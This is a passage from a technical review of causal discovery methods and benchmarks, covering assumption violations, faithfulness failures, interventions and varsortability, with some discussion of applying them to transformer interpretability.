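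A third procedure shrinks all the coefficients. They range from 0.12 to 0.24 at the mildest level and from 0.03 to 0.05 at the most severe. This makes links harder to detect, but nothing cancels, and every link would still show up with unlimited data.

Stein and colleagues calibrated each violation separately, so that the mildest level slightly worsens a simple baseline's performance and the most severe reduces it to chance where possible. We can therefore use the scores to rank algorithms under one violation, but not to tell which violation is worse.

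### Which algorithms made the most errors

The table gives scores on the window graph, averaged over all five levels. Lower is better.

| Algorithm | Approach | All violations | Deleted series | Outside variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VARLiNGAM | regression plus non-Gaussian noise | 0.408 | 0.384 | 0.067 |
| GVAR | regression on past values | 0.424 | 0.456 | 0.053 |
| DYNOTEARS | optimisation with a loop penalty | 0.445 | 0.376 | 0.029 |
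| NTS-NOTEARS | nonlinear version of the same | 0.445 | 0.481 | 0.102 |
| F-PCMCI | independence tests | 0.499 | 0.775 | 0.133 |
| SVAR-RFCI | independence tests | 0.517 | 0.823 | 0.205 |
| CausalPretraining | neural network trained on simulations | 0.530 | 0.810 | 0.272 |
| PCMCI+ | independence tests | 0.539 | 0.824 | 0.346 |
| Cross-correlation | baseline | 0.582 | 0.815 | 0.390 |
| PCMCI | independence tests | 0.601 | 0.896 | 0.381 |

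PCMCI did worse on average than the baseline, which correlates each series with delayed copies of the others. The deleted series badly hurt all four algorithms that use independence tests. DYNOTEARS and VARLiNGAM did best in that case, but they still made more than one error for every three true arrows.

The outside variables did little harm to the window graph, probably because they are fresh noise at each step and mostly create same-step correlations. They did more harm to the instantaneous graph, where DYNOTEARS scored 0.474 and VARLiNGAM 0.770. PCMCI+ and SVAR-RFCI scored 1.000 there, but this is because they leave same-step lines undirected, and the score counts each such line as one right arrow and one wrong one.

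The averages don't show how fast each algorithm gets worse as a violation grows stronger. Stein and colleagues describe curves of performance against violation strength for one violation, noise shared by all the series. PCMCI+ worsens steadily. VARLiNGAM starts out better, but its results vary more as the violation grows stronger. NTS-NOTEARS depends heavily on its settings, especially when the violation is mild. On some curves, errors fall as the violation grows stronger, though typically where the algorithm was already doing poorly.

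System size also matters. Under shared noise, increasing the number of series from 5 to 12 raised F-PCMCI's score from 0.377 to 0.944, while VARLiNGAM's barely changed, from 0.258 to 0.249.

Two violations together can do far more damage than either alone. VARLiNGAM scored 0.260 with shared noise in the process and 0.425 with shared noise in the measurements, where lower is better. With both, it scored 0.987, and no algorithm did better than 0.931, which is close to the score of an empty graph. Combining the two kinds of hidden confounding did less additional damage. DYNOTEARS scored 0.376 with the deleted series alone and 0.436 with both.

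The main results also use each algorithm's best settings, which a user couldn't identify without the true graph. When averaged over all the settings tried, NTS-NOTEARS's score worsened from 0.445 to 0.634, while VARLiNGAM's barely changed, from 0.408 to 0.420. Searching over too few lags hurt GVAR more than searching over too many, raising its score from 0.424 to 0.782 rather than 0.467.

### What combining algorithms gains

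Since the algorithms fail in different places, Stein and colleagues tried combining their graphs. On the window graph, a weighted sum with weights learned from separate simulations scored 0.362 (lower is better), compared with 0.387 for a plain average and 0.408 for the best single algorithm. The weighted sum also beat an oracle that picks the best algorithm for each violation (0.376), so its advantage must come from more than selecting the right algorithm. Larger neural networks did no better than VARLiNGAM alone, and no trained or averaged ensemble beat DYNOTEARS on the instantaneous graph.

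The weights came from simulations covering the same violations as the test, which gave the weighted sum an advantage it wouldn't have on unfamiliar data. A test on 500 sets of real river measurements, each with five series and a known summary graph, addresses this concern. The plain average scored 0.659 and the weighted sum 0.666, where lower is better. Both beat DYNOTEARS, the best single algorithm, which scored 0.715.

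The simulations were a fair guide to which algorithms to prefer on the real river data, since the same four (GVAR, VARLiNGAM, NTS-NOTEARS and DYNOTEARS) led on both, although in a different order. But the simulations did not predict the number of errors well. DYNOTEARS scored 0.715 on the rivers, about twice its 0.365 on the simulated summary graphs, even though the simulated figure already includes 33 kinds of violation.

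### Feedback is present but never tested

Stein and colleagues chose not to violate acyclicity. The program checks the same-step arrows for loops and redraws them until there are none. It allows delayed feedback, as in the two-series example above, where X1 and X2 affect each other. This feedback creates no loop in the window graph because the delayed arrows all point forward in time.

Such feedback is common in the denser systems. With seven series, four lags and a 15% chance of each delayed arrow, about five of the 21 pairs of series would affect each other in both directions. This estimate doesn't account for the program rejecting systems whose values grow without limit. Because the ordinary data include this feedback, no result isolates its effect.

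They give several reasons for the omission. True feedback within a step requires a different kind of simulator, such as one based on differential equations. Apparent feedback can also arise when measurements are too slow. The system then has a loop at one time scale but not at another, so the true graph is ambiguous. They also found it hard to define a gradual increase in feedback. This last reason seems the weakest, because the strength c of the return link in the introduction's feedback example provides such a scale, at least for linear systems that settle down.

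### Earlier tests of fully broken assumptions

Two earlier benchmarks mostly compared data that met an assumption with data that clearly broke it. In 2023, Montagna and colleagues tested 11 algorithms on more than 60,000 datasets without a time dimension. SCORE, DAS and NoGAM, which use score matching, were the most robust.

The "score" in score matching is the slope of the log probability density as one variable changes. Suppose X = e1 and Y = bX + e2, with Gaussian noise of variance 1. Then

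slope for Y = −e2, with variance 1
slope for X = −e1 + b·e2, with variance 1 + b²

Y has no outgoing arrows, so its slope contains only its own noise. Each outgoing arrow adds another term to a variable's slope, as X's arrow does here. The algorithms use this difference to find a variable with no outgoing arrows, remove it and repeat, which gives the causal order from last to first. A separate step then decides which arrows to keep.

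The exact version of this test requires each variable's noise to be added to the effect of its causes. Montagna and colleagues argue that the algorithms looked robust because, even without that assumption, the variable whose slope varies least tends to have no outgoing arrows. This cruder rule can fail. In the example, if the noise in Y had a different variance, the rule would pick Y only when Y varied more than X overall, which is common in simulations but not guaranteed in real data.

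The three algorithms were also robust mostly in how they ordered the variables. When a fifth of the pairs had a hidden common cause, the order was still reliable, but the step that selects arrows could not reject the false links.

Cancellation even improved the order. Montagna and colleagues explain that cancelling the direct arrow in the triangle leaves a chain, X1→X2→X3, which has the same order and fewer arrows. The improvement may be real, but that explanation doesn't fit the version of their procedure that Yi and colleagues describe, with X2 = f(X1) + U2 and X3 = f(X1) − X2 + U3, where U2 and U3 are noise. There, X3 equals U3 − U2, so X1 and X3 are independent until X2 is known, whereas in a chain they would be dependent until X2 is known.

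Yi and colleagues ran a similar benchmark in 2025 with 12 algorithms and eight violations. They focused on differentiable methods such as NOTEARS, the smooth minimisation that Zheng and colleagues introduced. These are the average SHDs on linear systems of ten variables:

| Algorithm | No violation | Hidden common causes | Measurement error | Cancellation | Rescaled variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
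| NOTEARS | 1.5 | 8.5 | 12.5 | 2.7 | 18.0 |
| GOLEM | 1.4 | 6.7 | 17.8 | 2.1 | 17.5 |
| DAGMA | 1.2 | 8.4 | 12.6 | 2.1 | 17.9 |
| PC | 12.4 | 18.1 | 19.4 | 13.9 | 12.4 |
| GES | 13.8 | 25.9 | 20.2 | 17.8 | 13.8 |

The first three rows show differentiable methods. Yi and colleagues call them robust because they still perform well when an assumption fails, not because their performance changes little. Hidden common causes increased NOTEARS's errors nearly sixfold and PC's by about half, but NOTEARS still made fewer errors because it started with far fewer.

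Their explanation relies on the *noise ratio*, the largest noise variance in the system divided by the smallest. Given enough data, minimising squared error finds the true graph if the ratio is below 1 + ξ/n, where n is the number of variables and ξ is the gap in fit between the true graph and the next best one. Measurement error raises the ratio because it adds more noise to variables that vary more. They calculate that cancellation raises it from 1 to 2. Above the limit, the theorem no longer guarantees that the method finds the true graph, but it doesn't predict how many errors will follow.

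The same reasoning helps explain the collapse under rescaling, where each variable is divided by its standard deviation. If Y = 2X + e2 and all noise has variance 1, rescaling Y shrinks its noise variance to 0.2 and raises the ratio of the noise variances to 5, without changing the causal graph.

The choice of equations mattered as much as the violation. When Yi and colleagues simulated hidden common causes with one family of nonlinear functions, the algorithm CAM made 10.4 errors and a neural version of NOTEARS made 17.0. When they generated the functions with a small neural network instead, CAM made 16.6 errors and the neural NOTEARS made 11.7.

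A table like the one above can't show how strong a violation must be before errors increase. NOTEARS's seven extra errors under hidden confounding might appear with the first few hidden causes or only near the tested strength. Plotting the errors at several strengths would show which.

Graded tests lose this advantage if their results are reduced to a single average. Stein and colleagues point out that two curves can cross and still have the same average, and that testing only five levels can miss sudden jumps between them.

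### Hiding the variables with the most outgoing arrows

Another way to increase confounding in steps is to hide the most influential variables first. In *CauScale*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network on simulated datasets with known graphs to output a graph for a new dataset in one pass. The method assumes no hidden confounding. To test it when that assumption fails, they simulated systems of 100 variables and 400 arrows, hid the h variables with the most outgoing arrows (h = 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64), and scored the method on the arrows among the rest.

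The measure was mean average precision, which is 100% when every true arrow ranks above every false one. On linear systems, it was 99.6% with no hidden variables, stayed above 97% with up to eight, and fell substantially with 64.

That fall could come from hidden common causes, from the loss of arrows, or both. Hiding 64 variables at random would leave only about 51 of the 400 arrows, and hiding the best-connected ones leaves fewer. Peng and colleagues attribute the fall to the lost structure. A useful control would hide the last 64 variables in the causal order, which would remove as many variables without hiding any common cause of those that remain.

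The good results with few hidden variables also may not apply to passive recordings. The training data mix ordinary observations with interventions on single variables in a ratio of 1 to the number of variables. If the test data use the same ratio, about 990 of the 1,000 observations in each test come from interventions, which make confounding much easier to recognise.

### Training a model to expect hidden causes

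*FoundCause* (Blöbaum, Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) trains a network on simulated systems with some variables withheld. The network outputs the probability of each arrow in the causal graph and, separately, the probability that each pair of variables shares a hidden cause.

For the second output, the network keeps a set of candidate hidden causes and estimates the probability S(i,k) that candidate k affects variable i. It then combines the candidates:

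P(i and j share a cause) = 1 − Π_k (1 − S(i,k)·S(j,k))

This is the probability that at least one candidate affects both variables, if all the effects are independent. The network adjusts this probability using statistics computed directly from the pair. It is also trained to handle deleted intermediate variables, because the true graph contains the arrow X1→X2 when X1 affects X2 only through a hidden variable.

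Blöbaum and colleagues compared FoundCause with FCI, an extension of PC that allows hidden common causes, and with CDFM, another pretrained network. The scores below are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and equal 1 when a method flags exactly the right pairs.

| Test data | FoundCause | FCI | CDFM |
|---|---|---|---|
| New systems from the training simulator | 0.299 | 0.197 | 0.111 |
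| Five semi-synthetic networks, well-connected variables hidden | 0.152 | 0.202 | 0.126 |
| 14 benchmark datasets, random variables hidden | 0.087 | 0.064 | 0.052 |

FoundCause did poorly even on data like its training data. An F1 of 0.087 means that precision and recall can't both be above 8.7%, so its flags are of little use for judging individual pairs. FCI's better result on the semi-synthetic networks suggests that some of what FoundCause learned was specific to its simulator.

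Predicting hidden causes didn't clearly help with the arrows either. When Blöbaum and colleagues removed the part of the network that predicts hidden causes and retrained the rest, the average F1 for arrows rose from 0.531 to 0.571. They trained each version only once, so the gain could be due to chance.

### From time steps to layers and tokens

The procedures for grading violations carry over to neural networks better than the error rates do. In a transformer, layers can replace time steps in the delayed triangle, and the remainder d measures how much of an early layer's effect on a later one remains. Deleting a series corresponds to leaving an attention head out of the recording.

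The generating equation fits layers badly because it applies the same coefficients at every step, whereas each layer has its own weights. GPT-2 Medium would also give a series of only 24 steps. It makes more sense to treat each component in each layer as a separate variable and each prompt as a sample, as in the benchmarks without time. Score matching succeeded at finding an order, but that is of little use here because the order of the layers is already known. The remaining task is to tell real links from confounded ones, which those algorithms failed to do.

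In token-by-token recordings, time order is meaningful, but the strength of a link can differ at every token because attention weights earlier tokens according to their content. TCD-Arena includes coefficients that change over time, but only at a few points in each series. Attention can also reach back much further than four steps, so the results for searching over too few lags are a warning for these recordings.

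If all the recorded features come from one layer and the text is fixed, the true graph has no arrows, as in the last section's control. TCD-Arena's score is undefined in that case because it divides by the number of true arrows.

The noise also differs, because the generator gives each series its own fresh noise, whereas a network's activations vary only with the text. The closest violation is noise shared by all the series. VARLiNGAM handled shared noise fairly well when it was the only violation, but every algorithm failed when shared measurement noise was added to it. An imperfect SAE might add errors of that kind.

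A researcher can try the deletion test on a real network without knowing its true graph. They would record every head, infer a graph, delete the recordings of the heads with the most outgoing arrows, and infer the graph again. New arrows between the remaining heads would show how much the method depends on a complete recording, although some could represent real effects that pass through the deleted heads.

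## When causes leave no visible dependence: tests of the faithfulness assumption

Causal faithfulness can fail in systems that have a reason to balance opposing effects. The usual defence of the assumption, that randomly drawn coefficients have zero probability of cancelling exactly, does not rule out this kind of balance. Mazaheri, Zhang and Uhler (2026), in *Relaxing Faithfulness with Intervention-Only Causal Discovery*, give the example of a gene A that affects C both directly and through B, where B compensates so that C stays stable when A changes. Evolution favours such arrangements, and training might favour them in a neural network.

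Even with random coefficients, causal effects can nearly cancel, leaving a dependence too weak for tests on finite data to detect. Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues (2012), in *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference*, worked out how common these near-cancellations are.

### How often routes nearly cancel

For any one faithful system, PC finds the right answer once it has enough data. But no fixed amount of data is enough for every faithful system, because two routes can come arbitrarily close to cancelling. Zhang and Spirtes (2003), in *Strong Faithfulness and Uniform Consistency in Causal Inference*, therefore proposed a stricter assumption. A system is *λ-strong-faithful* if every partial correlation is larger than λ in absolute value, except those that the graph implies are zero. (A partial correlation is what remains of the correlation between two variables after a linear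 regression has removed the influence of a chosen set of others.)

If the coefficient from M to Y in the introduction's cancellation example is 0.45 instead of 0.5, X and Y have a correlation of −0.09, so the system is faithful but not λ-strong-faithful for λ = 0.1. Zhang and Spirtes proved that PC's worst-case error shrinks with more data if λ is roughly 1/√n, where n is the number of samples. For 10,000 samples, λ is about 0.01.

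Even three variables can fail in several ways. If X→M has weight a, M→Y has weight b and X→Y has weight c, then a, b and c must all stay away from zero, and so must these sums:

- c + ab, for X and Y
- b + ac + a²b, for M and Y
- bc − a, for X and M given Y

The dependence between X and M given Y can vanish because Y is a collider, so conditioning on it adds a dependence that can cancel the one from the arrow X→M.

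A ten-variable system has 11,520 combinations of a pair of variables and a conditioning set, and a single partial correlation that is too small breaks the assumption. Uhler and colleagues simulated 10,000 random ten-variable systems with about two neighbours per variable and coefficients drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. Nearly all of them failed at λ = 0.1, about 90% failed at 0.01, and about 70% failed at 0.001. By the 1/√n rule, a million samples corresponds to λ = 0.001, so most of these systems would still lack the guarantee at that sample size.

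Some of these failures come from arrows with small coefficients, which may not matter much. Uhler and colleagues therefore repeated the simulations with coefficients of at least 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 in absolute value. This greatly reduced the failures in trees, where only one path joins any two variables and effects cannot cancel, but it made hardly any difference in graphs where many parallel paths join the same two variables. A transformer has many such paths because of its residual stream.

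The percentages are a poor guide to how many arrows PC would get wrong, because one bad value among thousands counts as a failure and PC may never run that test. But when Uhler and colleagues checked only linked pairs and small conditioning sets, which are close to what PC needs, the share of failures fell only slightly. The choice of coefficients matters more. *Hypersurfaces and their singularities in partial correlation testing* (Lin, Uhler and colleagues, 2012) describes the share of failures as a prior probability, which depends on the distribution assumed for the coefficients. The share would rise if the coefficients were concentrated near zero and fall if they were near ±1.

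Knowing the causal order removes the problem in linear systems, as Uhler and colleagues point out. If X and M come before Y, a regression of Y on both gives the direct effects, −1 and 0.5, even when the two routes cancel exactly. A method that regresses each activation on everything earlier in the network, roughly as Yin and colleagues do, is therefore much less exposed to cancellation than PC. It still needs data on the intermediate components, because regressing Y on X alone shows no effect.

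### Neural causal discovery on small random graphs

*Since Faithfulness Fails* (Olko, Gajewski et al., 2025) looked for the same problem in nonlinear systems. Its generator draws a random graph, then computes each variable from its direct causes using a separate small neural network with random weights and two hidden layers of eight units, and adds Gaussian noise.

To estimate λ for a dataset, Olko and colleagues compute a partial rank correlation for every pair of variables and every conditioning set. They use the true graph to identify which pairs should be independent, then choose the threshold, λ̂, that best separates those pairs from the rest, as measured by F1. In graphs of six variables with an average of one neighbour each, only about half of the systems were λ-strong-faithful at λ = 0.03, and 20% were λ-strong-faithful at λ = 0.1.

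λ̂ is a rough measure, especially when it is small. When Olko and colleagues drew repeated datasets of 10,000 samples from the same system, its standard deviation was about 11% of its value for estimates above 0.1 and 70% for estimates below 0.01. Rank correlation also misses U-shaped relationships, so a low λ̂ doesn't have to mean that routes cancel.

They then built a method that removes most other sources of error. For systems of five variables, it trains separate networks for each variable and each possible set of its causes, and scores every possible graph by how well it fits the data, with a penalty for each arrow. The search therefore cannot overlook the best-scoring graph. The networks also have the same architecture as the generator's.

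Even so, the method recovered only 35 of 90 graphs with 8,000 samples. This count ignores arrows whose direction the data cannot determine. The method recovered 6 graphs with 80 samples, 26 with 250 and 34 with 2,500. The systems it solved with 20 samples had a λ̂ of around 0.2, while those that needed 8,000 all had a λ̂ below 0.05.

More data helped more than those counts suggest. In ten further systems, the average number of wrong graphs that scored significantly better than the true one fell from 45.5 with 800 samples to 7.1 with 2,500 and 1.3 with 8,000. The average was still falling when the test stopped at 8,000 samples, though Olko and colleagues conclude that the field faces fundamental limits. The generator produced 100,000 points per dataset, so they could have tested larger samples.

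Training a network for every set of causes is impractical for larger graphs, so Olko and colleagues also tested four published methods that learn the graph and the networks together. They tested these methods on 30 graphs of each size. The table gives the average SHD, with F1 in brackets.

| Method | 5 variables | 10 variables | 30 variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCDI | 5.7 (0.60) | 16.9 (0.52) | 45.9 (0.73) |
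| BayesDAG | 3.9 (0.78) | 18.3 (0.56) | 51.7 (0.59) |
| DiBS | 2.6 (0.85) | 16.9 (0.61) | 68.0 (0.23) |
| SDCD | 5.4 (0.60) | 20.9 (0.54) | 62.8 (0.55) |

Olko and colleagues say that every method got more than half of the edges wrong. This is hard to reconcile with F1 scores of 0.85 for DiBS on the smallest graphs and 0.73 for DCDI on the largest, though none of these results is good.

On the ten-variable graphs, DCDI stopped improving after 250 samples and DiBS after about 800. Larger networks didn't help, and they made DCDI worse. The exhaustive method did best with the architecture that matched the generator's, averaging 1.2 errors. It made 3.6 errors with a single layer of four units and 4.0 with three layers of 16.

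The evidence that unfaithfulness causes these errors is a rank correlation of −0.46 between λ̂ and the four methods' average error, across 90 ten-variable systems with 8,000 samples each. But denser graphs tend to have both a lower λ̂ and more arrows to get wrong, which could produce much of this correlation. A better test would keep the graph fixed and vary only how nearly its routes cancel, as TCD-Arena does. In the abstract of the conference version, Olko and colleagues attribute the failures to errors in estimating the likelihood scores, an explanation their experiments support more directly.

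### XOR: two causes that matter only together

A cause can also leave no visible dependence when it has only one route to its effect. Let X and Y be independent fair coin flips, coded as 0 or 1. Z is 1 if exactly one of them is 1 (the "exclusive or", XOR), except that noise occasionally flips the result. Z is still 50–50 given X alone or Y alone, but X and Y together predict it almost perfectly.

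PC finds all three pairs independent in its first round of tests, so it returns a graph with no edges. Knowing the order doesn't help a linear regression here, because the best coefficients for X and Y are both zero.

This case also depends on the coincidence that the coins are fair. If Y were 1 with probability 0.6, then without noise Z would be 1 with probability 0.6 when X is 0 and 0.4 when X is 1, so X alone would help predict Z.

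In October 2026, Hourican and Quax (2026), in *Operationalising Weaker Faithfulness*, tested two ways to recover such links. One of them protects the links from X and Y to Z against deletion if

J = I(X,Y; Z) − I(X; Z) − I(Y; Z)

is more than 0.3 bits. I is mutual information, the amount that one side reveals about the other, so J measures what X and Y reveal jointly beyond the sum of what each reveals alone. For XOR, J is about 0.71 bits if noise flips 5% of the results and 0.19 if it flips 25%.

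Protection alone wasn't enough in a system that also contained W, a noisy copy of Z. An earlier step had discarded X as a candidate cause of Z because the two looked independent given W. Hourican and Quax changed that step to check whether adding another variable, such as Y, restores the dependence. With 10,000 samples per dataset, neither change alone recovered both parents in any of the 20 datasets, but the two together recovered them in all 20. Adding protection also introduced about one false link per dataset and lowered precision from 0.975 to 0.738.

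Finding the links does not show which variable is the effect. When X and Y are fair coin flips, any two of the three variables are independent, and the third is a noisy XOR of them. The data therefore fit X→Z←Y, X→Y←Z and Y→X←Z equally well, however many samples there are. If X and Y are known to come before Z, only X→Z←Y remains possible.

The other approach keeps every graph that fits a weaker version of faithfulness. These are its results on four-variable systems with 10,000 samples:

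| System | Datasets where it kept every possible graph |
|---|---|
| XOR, 10% noise | 42 of 50 |
| XOR, 45% noise | 48 of 50 |
| XOR, 49% noise | 12 of 50 |
| Ordinary chain | 42 of 50 (PC: 49) |

At 45% noise, J is far below the protection threshold, so this approach can find relationships that protection misses. At 49% noise, most of its answers contained a false claim, usually that a link was absent. It also worked less well on larger systems, returning at least one graph for 188 of 200 datasets with four variables but only 51 of 200 with eight. None of the 400 searches with 12 or 20 variables had finished when Hourican and Quax stopped them.

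In the study's neural application, Hourican and Quax added artificial XOR variables to recordings of six biological neurons in cultured slices of mouse cortex. When the XOR variables' parents were fair coins, the version with both changes recovered the planted pair in 59 of 60 datasets, and the other versions never did. When the parents instead had the neurons' firing rates, every version recovered the pair every time, which is consistent with the 60% example.

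Those results show that the method can keep a planted relationship against a realistic background, but they don't establish whether any link between the real neurons is correct, because the true graph is unknown. In a larger panel of 18 neurons, no relationship passed the protection threshold, though weaker joint effects are still possible. The approach that keeps every possible graph returned nothing in 740 attempts, each limited to 60 seconds.

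### Intervening before testing for independence

Mazaheri and colleagues use *hard interventions* instead of independence tests. A hard intervention cuts a variable off from its causes and sets it by some outside rule. Their method relies on an assumption they call *intervention-immediacy faithfulness*, which holds that intervening on A changes the distribution of each of its "most immediate children", even while other interventions hold any set of other variables fixed. B is a most immediate child of A if the arrow A→B is the only directed path from A to B.

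This permits cancellation because it requires a visible effect only where there is a single route. In the X, M, Y system, M is a most immediate child of X, but Y isn't until an intervention holds M fixed. The method works in two steps:

1. Intervene on each variable alone and draw an arrow to everything that changes. Then add an arrow wherever a chain of arrows already leads from one variable to another.
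2. For each arrow, hold the target's other candidate causes fixed and intervene on the source. Delete the arrow if the target does not change.

The results below compare the cancellation system with a plain chain, X→M→Y.

| Intervention | Cancellation system | Chain |
|---|---|---|
| Change X | only M changes | M and Y change |
| Change M | Y changes | Y changes |
| Hold M, change X | Y changes | Y doesn't change |

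After step 1, both systems have the same three arrows, because X→M and M→Y imply a candidate arrow X→Y even when X has no visible effect on Y. Step 2 keeps X→Y in the cancellation system and deletes it from the chain.

The argument works for any acyclic graph. Every variable with children has at least one most immediate child, because no path from the variable to its earliest child passes through another child. Chains of these visible effects therefore connect each variable to everything downstream of it. In step 2, holding the other candidate causes fixed blocks every indirect path, so only a direct arrow can produce a change.

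In a linear system with a minimum effect size of λ, the assumption requires only that every coefficient have an absolute value of at least λ. For ten arrows with coefficients drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, at most 10% of systems fail at λ = 0.01. Uhler and colleagues found a failure rate of about 90% for ordinary faithfulness in graphs of similar size, although their λ is a correlation, whereas λ here is an effect per unit of intervention.

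For n variables, the method needs up to n + n(n − 1)/2 interventional experiments (55 for ten variables), and some may have to control n − 1 variables at once. If an experiment can control only a few variables, the method may be unable to delete some false arrows. It also assumes that there are no hidden confounders.

Mazaheri and colleagues tested the new method on 30 random graphs with ten variables and about 25 arrows. They compared it with PC and with IGSP, which combines recordings with interventions. When each intervention moved its target by ten standard deviations of the noise, and there was no limit on how many variables the new method could control, it made about four errors, fewer than either alternative. At one standard deviation, it did no better than they did. The comparison is uneven because only the new method could request extra interventions.

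They also report a test of path cancellation, in which PC and IGSP made 15 to 19 errors and the new method made about six with interventions of five standard deviations. But the coefficients in that test lie between −0.1 and 0.1, so a path through one intermediate variable has a strength of at most 0.01, too weak to cancel most direct effects. The test mostly shows that strong interventions detect weak arrows better than observational data does. The adjustable triangle in TCD-Arena would test cancellation more directly.

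XOR breaks this assumption too. Setting X to 1 leaves Z a fair coin flip, because Y is still random. Intervening on one variable at a time therefore shows no effect on Z, so step 1 misses the arrows from X and Y to Z, which step 2 could have confirmed.

### Whether patching counts as a hard intervention

Mazaheri and colleagues' definition is meant for gene knockouts, but it also fits activation patching if the patch replaces a component's whole activation. The new value comes from another prompt, so earlier layers no longer affect that component in the current run.

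Adding a vector to an activation is a *soft* intervention, because the activation still responds to earlier layers. If M were shifted by a constant, it would still respond to X, and the two routes to Y would still cancel. Patching can also be partial. If the graph treats an attention head as one variable, replacing its activation at a single word leaves the head responding to the prompt at every other word.

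The replacement values also need to come from prompts that differ systematically from the originals. If a researcher patches X with values from randomly chosen prompts, X keeps the same distribution, and so do M and Y in the example. A method that compares distributions would then find no effect.

Patching also has an advantage over gene knockouts, since a researcher can run a network on the same prompt with and without the patch. In a network that computes XOR, flipping X changes Z on every prompt. The changes average to zero, because half go from 0 to 1 and half from 1 to 0, but their average size is 1. A researcher who records the size of each change will find an effect that doesn't appear in Z's distribution.

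Ordinary circuit discovery often patches one component at a time, which matches only step 1. Step 2 also requires holding the intermediate components fixed. The known order of the layers rules out many arrows in advance, but GPT-2 Medium still has about 71,000 pairs of attention heads in different layers. Testing that many pairs may be feasible, but the billion or so pairs of SAE features between two layers are probably too many to test. Holding many components at values from other prompts can also put the network in states it doesn't normally enter, and backup heads may respond to the patch.

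### Learning how much a weak association means

If patching every pair is impractical, a researcher could patch some pairs and use the results to interpret recordings of the rest. *Causal Discovery Grounding and the Naturalness Assumption* (Soares, Koukorinis and colleagues, 2026) proposes a principle, *naturalness*, that could support this. Under naturalness, the strength of an association limits the strength of the causal effect behind it, so two strong influences cannot cancel and leave only a weak association.

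In one example, a hidden variable U affects V1 with strength a and V2 with strength b, and V1 affects V2 with strength c. The covariance of V1 and V2 is ab + c, which is zero if c = −ab. Faithfulness would then wrongly imply that V1 has no effect on V2. Naturalness is the weaker assumption that c is unlikely to be large when ab + c is small. A Bayesian model uses randomised trials on similar problems to learn how large c can plausibly be.

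Earlier attempts to relax strong faithfulness did not include experiments. Spirtes and Zhang (2015), in *A Uniformly Consistent Estimator of Causal Effects under the k-Triangle-Faithfulness Assumption*, proposed a weaker condition, which leaves some cases undecided. They acknowledged that it was unclear whether their changes made the assumption substantially more likely to hold.

Soares and colleagues consider one cause and one effect at a time, and they say their main limitation is the need for trials. Trials are much easier to run in a neural network than in a hospital. A researcher could patch a few thousand pairs of components, learn how the association between two components limits the effect of one on the other, and then patch a few hundred more pairs to test whether the limit holds.

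## How simulated data can give away the causal order

Near-cancellation can make a simulated system harder to recover than its designer intended. Random coefficients can also make one far too easy. Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald (2021), in *Beware of the Simulated DAG!*, found that in many simulated SCMs the variance of the variables grows along the causal order, so a method can nearly recover the graph by sorting the variables by variance. (A DAG, or directed acyclic graph, is a causal graph without loops.)

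### Sorting by variance

Take this chain:

X1 = e1
X2 = X1 + e2
X3 = X2 + e3

Each variable in the chain X1 → X2 → X3 equals the one before it plus noise of variance 1, so the variances are 1, 2 and 3. Sorting by variance therefore gives the correct order. Regressing each variable on those before it then gives the arrows, because X3 has a coefficient of 1 on X2 and 0 on X1. The PC algorithm, by contrast, can't determine the direction of the arrows in a chain.

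Reisach and colleagues call this two-step method *sortnregress*. They define *varsortability* as, roughly, the share of directed paths that lead from a variable with lower variance to one with higher variance. At a varsortability of 1, sorting the variables by variance recovers the causal order exactly, and at 0.5 it does no better than chance. If no other path connects a cause and its effect, a coefficient with an absolute value above 1 guarantees that the effect has the higher variance. Two-thirds of coefficients drawn from the usual range of 0.5 to 2 are that large. Varsortability averaged above 0.94 in the linear systems that Reisach and colleagues simulated.

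On graphs of 50 variables, sortnregress matched NOTEARS and GOLEM, two of the differentiable methods in Yi and colleagues' benchmark. When Reisach and colleagues *standardised* the data, rescaling every variable to a variance of 1, sortnregress did no better than a random ordering. NOTEARS also did far worse, as did the version of GOLEM that assumes equal noise variances. Reisach and colleagues used only ten systems per setting, but Yi and colleagues later found the same large drop in performance.

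The squared error that NOTEARS minimises explains much of this. In the chain, the arrow X1→X2 leaves an error of 1 for X1 and 1 for the noise in X2, or 2 in total. The reversed arrow leaves 2 for X2 and 0.5 for X1, or 2.5, so the true direction has the lower error. But if X1 is a length and someone records it in millimetres instead of centimetres, its variance becomes 100. The total is then 101 for the true arrow and 52 for the reversed one, so minimising the error favours the wrong direction.

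### What standardising leaves behind

Standardising removes the differences in variance but leaves the correlations unchanged. In the chain, the correlation is 0.71 between X1 and X2 and 0.82 between X2 and X3, and it would be 0.87 between X3 and a fourth variable. The direction in which the correlations rise is therefore a clue to the direction of the arrows.

*A Scale-Invariant Sorting Criterion to Find a Causal Order* (Reisach, Tami and colleagues, 2023) extended this to other graphs using R², the share of a variable's variance that a regression on all the other variables explains. In a ten-variable version of the chain, R² rises from 0.50 for the first variable to 0.94 for the ninth. Only the last variable, at 0.90, is out of order, because there is no later variable to help predict it.

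R² rises along a causal chain because later variables inherit more variance while their own noise stays the same size. Reisach and Tami's team proved that the noise's share of the variance approaches zero as a chain gets longer if the average logarithm of the coefficients' absolute values is positive. For coefficients between 0.5 and 2, that average is about 0.15, so variables late in a long chain are almost completely determined by the variables before them.

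One test of sorting by R² used standardised data from 1,000 simulated systems with 20 variables each. In graphs with a few highly connected hubs, sorting by R² usually predicted the effects of interventions better than PC and FGES, which searches for a well-fitting graph. In graphs with randomly placed arrows, it matched them only when the R² pattern was close to perfect. The scoring favoured PC and FGES because it counted any true link they left undirected as correctly directed.

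Real data may not have these patterns. In measurements of 11 signalling molecules in cells, for which experts broadly agree on the causal graph, varsortability was only 0.57. R²-sortability was higher, at 0.82, but sorting by R² still made 14.4 errors on average, compared with 11.4 for PC and 17 for an empty graph.

### Generators that control scale as they go

In *Standardizing Structural Causal Models*, Ormaniec, Sussex and colleagues (2024) standardise each variable before using it to generate other variables. They call the result an *internally standardised SCM*, or iSCM. In the chain, X2 becomes (X1 + e2)/√2, and X3 is then (X2 + e3)/√2.

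| Chain | Variances | Correlations | Noise variances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1, 2, 3 | 0.71, 0.82 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Standardised afterwards | 1, 1, 1 | 0.71, 0.82 | 1, 1/2, 1/3 |
| Internally standardised | 1, 1, 1 | 0.71, 0.71 | 1, 1/2, 1/2 |

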